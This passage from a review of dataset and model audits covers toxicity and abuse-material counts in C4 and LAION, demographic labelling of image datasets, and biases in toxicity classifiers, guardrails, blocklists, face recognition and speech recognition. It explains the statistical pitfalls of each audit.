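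Mendu and colleagues also had two experts label 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the pages that the experts called toxic, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. For hate and violence, the figures were only 61 and 73 percent, partly because the model mistook news reports of hateful acts for support of those acts.

Audits have put C4's toxicity rate at 5.75, 2.1 and 0.01 percent. Each used a different definition and a different tool, so none of these rates is simply the correct one. Ranking several datasets within one audit is more informative than comparing rates from two audits.

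### Disguised spam in Chinese

Word lists are weakest where writers use euphemisms. On Chinese websites, "old driver" can mean someone who shares pornography, and "Venetian", the name of a casino resort, appears in gambling spam. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs no list. Software repeatedly merges characters that often occur side by side in a small sample of the dataset, until it has a vocabulary of common strings, called tokens. A language model then uses web search results for each token to assign it to one of six categories: normal, adult, gambling, gaming, online video or anomalous. The auditors count how often the tokens in each category occur, and call everything outside the normal category pollution.

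In a test on one dataset, a 0.25 percent sample gave category totals within about 5 percent of the full count and ran 148 times faster. Across 11 Chinese datasets, pollution ranged from 0.50 percent in WuDao to 83.38 percent in the Chinese part of OSCAR, where most of it was adult content. In mC4 it was 25.41 percent, nearly all gambling. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens identified, 96 percent occurred in only one dataset, so a blocklist made for one dataset would miss most of the spam in another.

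Zhang and colleagues also audited one Chinese snapshot of Common Crawl for each year from 2021 to 2026. Pollution was 35 percent in 2021, rose to 63 percent by 2023, fell back to 35 percent in 2024 and reached 80 percent in 2026. With one snapshot a year, changes in the Chinese web are hard to distinguish from changes in which sites the crawler visited.

These percentages cover only tokens of at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, so the calculation leaves out much ordinary text and gives long spam phrases extra weight. The 68.72 percent of the 2026 snapshot that Zhang and colleagues describe as adult content is a share of these longer tokens, not of pages or of all text. Gaming and video spam is also not toxic in the usual sense. The method is better suited to comparing datasets than to measuring how much of any one of them is harmful.

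### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Classifiers can also estimate who appears in a dataset, and with whom or what. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly every person in the dataset. Their copy had about 91 percent of the original image-text pairs because some images were no longer online.

First, an object detector drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

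Next they needed classifiers that would work on blurred, crowded or badly cropped pictures. They had three AI models label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear, kept 100,000 on which the models mostly agreed, and trained a gender classifier on them. For race and ethnicity, they collected images whose captions contained words, such as country names, associated with one of seven groups. They kept only the images that all three models assigned to the same group, and trained a second classifier on them. The two classifiers then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

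About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. The race classifier marked more than half of the boxes as unclear. White people appear in about 28 percent, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group.

To look for harmful associations, the team picked out images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

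| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These changes are also relative, so an increase of 206 percent would take a group that made up 2 percent of the dataset to about 6 percent of the images with crime words. White people would still be the largest group in those images because the dataset contains so many more of them. The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 40 percent of captions for people perceived as Middle Eastern were negative, compared with 33 percent for men and 21 percent for women.

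A caption that contains a crime word may describe a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than accuse the person in the picture. The figures show which groups appear near crime words, and a model can learn that association whatever the caption meant.

A more serious worry is that the race classifier may have learned to associate the Middle East with war. Its training images came from captions that named particular countries, and many of the captions naming Middle Eastern countries may come from war news. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the race classifier uses context in the same way, it may be more likely to label a man as Middle Eastern when he stands near soldiers or weapons, which would inflate the association with crime words.

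### The objection to labelling race by appearance

Many people object to any attempt to infer race from a photograph. Race is a social category and not a visible property, a stranger's guess may not match how people describe themselves, and a machine that sorts faces by race could aid surveillance. The gender labels have a similar problem because they exclude people who are neither men nor women.

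Girrbach and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their labels as perceived race and gender, make no claims about how the people in the pictures identify, and release the labels and classifiers only to researchers who agree to conditions. They argue that AI models learn from appearances, so an audit of what models learn has to record appearances too. Captions alone would not be enough, because they often include little information about the people in the picture.

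The team tested the labels on 648 images, which two people labelled independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the human judges, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that does not make its labels correct. The humans' own disagreement means that the judgement is considerably subjective, and a better classifier could do little to fix that.

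The judges disagreed more about some groups than others, often over whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, or whether someone was Middle Eastern or South Asian. The largest increase in crime words, 206 percent, is therefore for one of the groups that were hardest to label consistently. An increase that large is unlikely to come entirely from moderate labelling errors, unless those errors depend on the scene, as they would if the classifier used weapons or uniforms as cues. The smaller increases, such as 13 percent for South Asian people, are less certain.

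A second audit shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) studied the 2024 re-release of the full multilingual collection that includes LAION-2B-en. They sampled about a million links, retrieved 464,161 images and found 79,902 usable faces, which they labelled with two widely used tools, FairFace and DeepFace. With both tools, men, White people and adults aged 20 to 39 were the most common groups. But the share of men was 57 to 61 percent with FairFace and above 70 percent with DeepFace. That gap is many times larger than the margin of error they calculated, about half a percentage point, which covers only sampling error. The results also differed on whether Black women were over- or under-represented relative to the numbers of Black people and women.

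Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that angry faces were disproportionately male and happy faces disproportionately female, whichever tool supplied the gender labels. But both results rest on the same emotion classifier, which was right about 66 percent of the time on a standard test. Earlier studies had found demographic bias in the internet photographs that researchers use to train such classifiers. The classifier may therefore have learned to label men's faces as angry, and the audit cannot separate that bias from a real skew in LAION.

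### Matching known images of child abuse

The law forbids auditors to look for or keep child sexual abuse material, so they can neither read the data to find it nor freely run their own classifier. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for this material mainly by matching digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from images. Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints from images they have confirmed as abusive. A matching tool calculates a new image's fingerprint and looks for it in the database.

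An exact fingerprint changes completely if any detail of the file changes. A perceptual fingerprint, the kind Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture, so it catches more copies but can occasionally produce a false match. Thiel used both kinds, as well as classifiers that flagged images not yet in the databases. According to *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, from the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, the researchers did not view any abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

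The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media reported that it found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset down and later republished it without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material.

Like the count of abusive pictures in ImageNet, this count is not a rate, because Thiel began with the entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be explicit. The total is also too low. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30 percent of the links were already dead, so some images that developers had used for training could no longer be checked. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the search found. Fingerprints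 also identify only images that an organisation has already catalogued, so a dataset with no matches could still contain uncatalogued ones.

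## How reliable the tools for detecting toxicity are

Most counts of toxic content in large datasets, including the Hate Content Rate for LAION's captions, depend on classifiers that make mistakes. When the content is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 0.5 percent of texts are hateful, and a classifier catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 texts, 500 are hateful, and the classifier flags 400 of those. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 others. So 995 of its 1,395 flags, about 71 percent, are wrong. An auditor who just counts the flags will report a rate of 1.4 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

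An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the count:

- true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example this gives (1.395 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 0.5 percent. But a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the auditor believes the rate is 1.2 percent when it is really 1 percent, the corrected share falls to 0.25 percent, half the true figure. Someone would have to check roughly 10,000 harmless texts by hand to tell those two rates apart.

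If half of the texts were hateful, only about 1 percent of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. A classifier can therefore do well on a test set full of abuse and badly on ordinary text. Researchers often build test sets by searching for offensive words, because a random sample contains so little hate speech. In one widely used collection of 24,783 tweets, annotators called 83 percent hateful or offensive. *HateDay* (2024) describes a more realistic test, on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. Publicly available models did much worse on these than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages, partly because they confused hate speech with merely offensive language.

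### Google's Perspective API

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity was the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A user sends it text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 evaluated it as a detection system, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Jigsaw plans to close the service on December 31, 2026.

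Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxic content does not always drive people away. In one experiment, removing it from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The people who labelled the training data also worked to a looser standard, under which a comment could count as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make someone leave. And many researchers used the score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. When other researchers compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, its best F1 score was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.)

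Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses, or what it replies to. It can therefore give a high toxicity score to a text that quotes abuse in order to object to it. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits, so an auditor who submitted whole web pages would have measured little more than their opening paragraphs.

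The scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean about a 1 percent chance in a collection where one text in 200 is toxic.

Jigsaw also retrained the model repeatedly, without version numbers and often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models produce toxic continuations. Perspective had scored the set before September 2020. When they rescored it in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. They report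 a 49 percent fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46 percent.

They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that had kept each model's score from when the model was added. The scores of 13 models changed, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. An OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), although its text was the same.

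The newer scores may well be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to fix its faults, but comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. A developer who compares a new model's score today with an old published score could report an improvement that comes entirely from changes to Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts they compare and to publish the date of scoring.

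After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to do that. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. They also acknowledge that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse. In one test under realistic conditions, Perspective was poor at detecting hate speech but better than the academic models.

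### Dialect and mentions of identity

Some of the first evidence of bias in toxicity classifiers came from Jigsaw itself. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifiers had learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity because it appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic, which implies that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

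To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they used the affected terms harmlessly. The chance that a random toxic test sentence would score higher than a random harmless one rose from 95.2 to 96.0 percent, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely fell. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The bias was therefore partly fixable, at least on template sentences, which are much simpler than what people write.

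Classifiers can also rate harmless text as toxic because of its dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example from African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and the equivalent sentence in the dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95 percent.

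Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two popular sets of labelled tweets and compared how often each wrongly flagged tweets in different dialects. The first classifier called 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English (English typical of white users). The second wrongly called 26.0 percent of tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5 percent in white-aligned English. The 46.3 percent figure does not apply to everyday tweets, because the builders of the first dataset collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon.

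Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers in conditions closer to everyday use. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods ("Black-aligned") and 14.5 million by people whose language resembled that of mostly white ones ("white-aligned"). The classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped to build labelled 17.3 percent of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, and 6.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. Of the 11 negative labels across all five datasets, nine went significantly more often to Black-aligned tweets, one showed no difference, and one, for racism, went more often to white-aligned tweets.

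Differences in content between the two groups of tweets may explain why one is flagged more often, even if the tool makes no more mistakes on it. Sap and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, such as a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear, so vocabulary seems to explain only part of it.

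Some of the bias comes from the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5 percent of the answers were "yes" when the workers saw only the text. The share fell to 33.1 percent when they were told the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

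Faulty human labels can also make an audit find bias that does not exist. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (Mishra and Gorana, 2021) tested commercial speech recognition on recordings of 112 students in India. The software seemed to make more mistakes with rural speakers because the hired transcribers had tidied up those speakers' grammar. The gap disappeared once the researchers corrected the transcripts.

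The dialect studies used classifiers that are now old, but newer tests still find the bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model from Unitary, and found that its average toxicity score for African American English was 1.8 times that for standard American English. For the category "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. Because these are ratios of average scores, they do not show how many harmless texts would cross a given threshold. Unitary also makes Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, and trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Auditors who switch from Perspective to Detoxify may therefore still face some of the same faults.

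### Filters that remove text by and about minorities

Dataset builders use similar tools to decide what to remove. C4's builders removed any page containing a word from a blocklist originally used to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset without this filter, which left 395 million documents instead of 365 million, and studied the documents it had removed.

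"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" examined the blocklist used to filter C4, a dataset of web text. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the documents that software classified as African American English and 32 percent of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those it classified as white-aligned English. The paper also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

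Dodge and colleagues found that, of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to cause the blocklist to remove a page. They read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist therefore removed most of the pages in this sample correctly, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships.

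Blocklists make African American English scarcer in training data, but it would still be rare without them. It makes up 0.07 percent of the documents left in C4, and the removal rate implies that its share would have been only about 0.1 percent without the blocklist. The software used to identify the dialect was developed on tweets, which differ from web pages. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites shares between 0.007 and 0.18 percent for major training datasets.

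*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The study took sentences from Common Crawl that at least one filter had flagged, and compared how often each system flagged sentences mentioning different groups. The table leaves out the fourth filter, HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

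| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of sexual words (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list of slurs (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

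The study design does not fully support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that these systems over-flag transgender people and women. The comparison included only sentences that had already been flagged, which can create differences that do not exist on the web as a whole. Suppose a word list flags 1 percent of all sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags a different 1 percent, but only for the first group. Among the flagged sentences, the word list would account for half of those about the first group and all of those about the second, even though it treats the groups identically. A random sample of all sentences that mention each group would avoid this problem.

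Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate the systems' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so they could keep one they considered toxic. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged.

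### The case for filtering anyway

Unfiltered web text contains a lot of pornography and abuse, and much of the abuse targets the same minorities whose writing the filters remove. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl even after filtering. Stranisci and colleagues cite evidence that filtering out toxic text reduces models' unsafe output but also weakens their general performance somewhat.

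A filter can also be useful even if most of what it removes is harmless. The classifier in the opening example would remove 80 percent of the hateful texts and only 1 percent of the others, reducing the hateful share from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. A dataset builder with billions of pages can easily do without the lost texts if they are spread evenly across the data. The trade-off is much worse if the filter removes two-fifths of everything written in one dialect, and a good average result doesn't help a person whose own post is wrongly deleted.

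The evidence against crude filters is therefore stronger than the evidence against filtering in general. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists but do not object to all cleaning. Stranisci and colleagues want builders to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups. That would let a builder find a problem like the one in C4 before training a model.

### Language models as judges

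A language model can use the context of a whole sentence, so it should be better than a word list at distinguishing the use of a slur from a discussion of it. But GPT-4o still missed many of the hateful pages in the audit by Mendu and colleagues.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared older and newer tools on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that experts wrote or checked in their own languages. Many of the harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" contains a word that another sentence uses as an insult. The implicit hate sentences express contempt for a group without slurs or profanity.

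| System | Harmless flagged, English | Implicit hate missed, English | Missed, Arabic | Missed, Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The last three systems are language models built as guardrails. In English, the large Qwen3Guard made far fewer mistakes of both kinds than the word list or the classifier. PolyGuard caught almost all the implicit hate but also flagged most of the harmless sentences. A different threshold would change that balance, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. In English, the classifier did so 52 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the large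 Qwen3Guard reached 84 percent and PolyGuard 87 percent. Human annotators scored 99 percent on a comparable measure.

The improvement varied by language. Averaged over nine of the 11 languages, the score rose from 65 percent for the small Qwen3Guard to 81 percent for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55 to 59 percent, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 54 percent. The classifier's low miss rate in Hindi is misleading, because it also flagged 58 percent of the harmless sentences. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below human annotators.

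These results probably understate what language models can do. Guardrails are designed to check requests to a chatbot, not to find hate speech, and the largest one tested has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The harmless sentences were also chosen to be difficult, so the false alarm rate of 26 percent would not apply to ordinary web pages. On the other hand, HateCheck has been public for years, and some of the models may have seen its sentences in training. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds systems of this kind.

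Guardrails also differ in what they flag. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard but only 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, partly because their developers define harm differently. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each had a kappa of about 0.50 with the Shutterstock word list. They may be flagging text because of the same words that are on the list, or they may be detecting the same sexual content.

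An auditor can write a definition of toxicity into the instructions for some of these models, which Perspective never allowed. But the result depends on the exact wording, and the company that runs a model may replace it without notice, as Jigsaw did. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, publish their instructions and settings, and use human labels where they can.

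## Testing commercial systems on balanced sets of people

An auditor can find out how well a product works for different people without seeing its code or training data. The auditor collects photographs or recordings with known correct answers, with each group well represented, and submits them to the product as a customer would. The auditor then calculates the product's error rate for each group and each combination of groups.

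If a test set is unbalanced and most people in it are white men, the overall score mainly shows how well the product works for them. Results for small groups are also unreliable. In a set with only 22 darker-skinned women, one extra mistake raises their error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested products that label a face as male or female. It first examined two existing benchmarks, or standard test sets. IJB-A, from the US government, had 500 people, and Adience had 2,194 whose photographs were clear enough to label. Buolamwini and Gebru rated one photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that dermatologists use, and called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker". Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A and 86.2 percent of Adience.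 Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 and 7.4 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Governments publish the photographs under licences that allow reuse. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type, and the researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance.

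In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test set | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft error rate | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ error rate | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM error rate | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

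The error rate for darker women is the share of them that the product labelled male. (The paper defines it as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would be the share of a product's labels that were wrong, but the figures only add up as the share of each group that the product mislabelled.)

Microsoft could have advertised its product as 93.7 percent accurate. That figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by their size:

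- Overall error = (0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 6.3 percent

If the test set had the same mix of people as IJB-A, with 4.4 percent darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent lighter-skinned men, the same four error rates would give an overall error of 2.2 percent. The product would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women.

Comparing error rates by skin type alone can also mislead, because it hides differences between men and women. Face++ misclassified 16.5 percent of darker-skinned people and 4.7 percent of lighter-skinned people, but almost all the darker-skinned people it misclassified were women. It misclassified fewer than 1 percent of darker-skinned men.

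### Objections to the design

The European photographs were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose 437 photographs were of good, consistent quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but poor photographs are unlikely to explain it. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

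Another objection is that the error rates depend on where the cut-off between the two labels is set. These products estimate how likely a face is to be male or female, and a different cut-off could have labelled more women correctly but more men incorrectly. Buolamwini and Gebru replied that the companies had chosen the cut-offs and gave customers no way to change them. A single cut-off for everyone also cannot by itself explain why a product does so much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women.

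A similar dispute followed a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in which Amazon's Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, while its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with such a default and so little guidance was dangerous. Amazon's point is fair about what the software can do, but an auditor also needs to know how it performs when customers keep the default settings.

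The products used only two gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two, though they called them reductionist, so their results don't measure how the products treat transgender or non-binary people.

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, so an accuracy gap in one does not prove a gap in the other. Buolamwini and Gebru left face recognition to future work.

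### Where face recognition stands now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of face recognition algorithms for such gaps. Companies submit them voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs that it keeps private. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested worked better for some groups than for others.

Face recognition can fail by not recognising two photographs of the same person (a miss) or by treating two people as one (a false match). A miss at an airport gate may delay a traveller by a few minutes, but a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, mostly of Black people. It blames careless police work as well as the software.

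To measure false matches, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it makes 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. Region of birth stands in for race, which NIST's records do not include.

In the results from March 2025, misses varied fairly little between groups, but false matches varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the ten best algorithms averaged 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65.

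NIST attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is training data that included too few faces from a group.

The most extreme ratios are unreliable because they compare small groups. Some apparent false matches may also be clerical errors, such as a visa photograph filed under the wrong name, and these may be more common in some countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the gap between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. Klare has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's photographs differ from those many customers use.

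As algorithms improve, the gaps shrink in absolute terms but not always in relative terms. If error rates fall from 2 to 1 percent for men and from 4 to 2 percent for women, the gap halves, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their algorithms. The error ratios for region, sex and age narrowed for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, widened for SenseTime, and showed mixed changes for the other four.

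Relative gaps still matter because errors become much more common with poor-quality photos. The algorithm that performed best on police mugshots missed about one person in 500 with those photos, but about one in 30 with photos from an airport-style kiosk. NIST's demographic tests do not cover surveillance footage, where errors are likely to be even more common.

Police usually search a whole gallery of faces, which gives more chances for a false match. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, one example shows about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, no group had more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains part of the 200-fold gap, but far from all of it. NIST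 warns that the figures would change with a different gallery. In NIST's 2019 tests, however, the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false matches, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

### Speech recognition

Researchers have applied the same design to software that turns speech into text. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They selected 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. They then compared each product's transcript with one by human experts:

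- word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's product was the most accurate, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's was the least, at 45 and 23 percent. Unlike in *Gender Shades*, men fared worse than women. The rate was 41 percent for Black men, 30 percent for Black women, 21 percent for white men and 17 percent for white women. Averages again understate the problem. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23 percent of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers' clips, and transcripts that inaccurate may be useless.

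To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues then compared 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain the gap. They concluded that the software had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because its training data included too few recordings of them.

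The main weakness is that the white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. Some of the eastern interviews were on cassette tape. The identical phrases do not solve this problem, because they come from the same recordings. The errors among Black speakers are better evidence, because they rose with the number of features of African American English in a clip. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20 percent, close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento.

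Later studies have confirmed that accuracy depends on dialect, but they disagree about which sex fares worse. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites an audit in which women who spoke minority dialects had the highest error rates. Newer software has not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, so the study does not show whether the gap for African American English has changed.

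*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures. It reports that the five companies did not disclose the racial gap in speech recognition before or after the audit.

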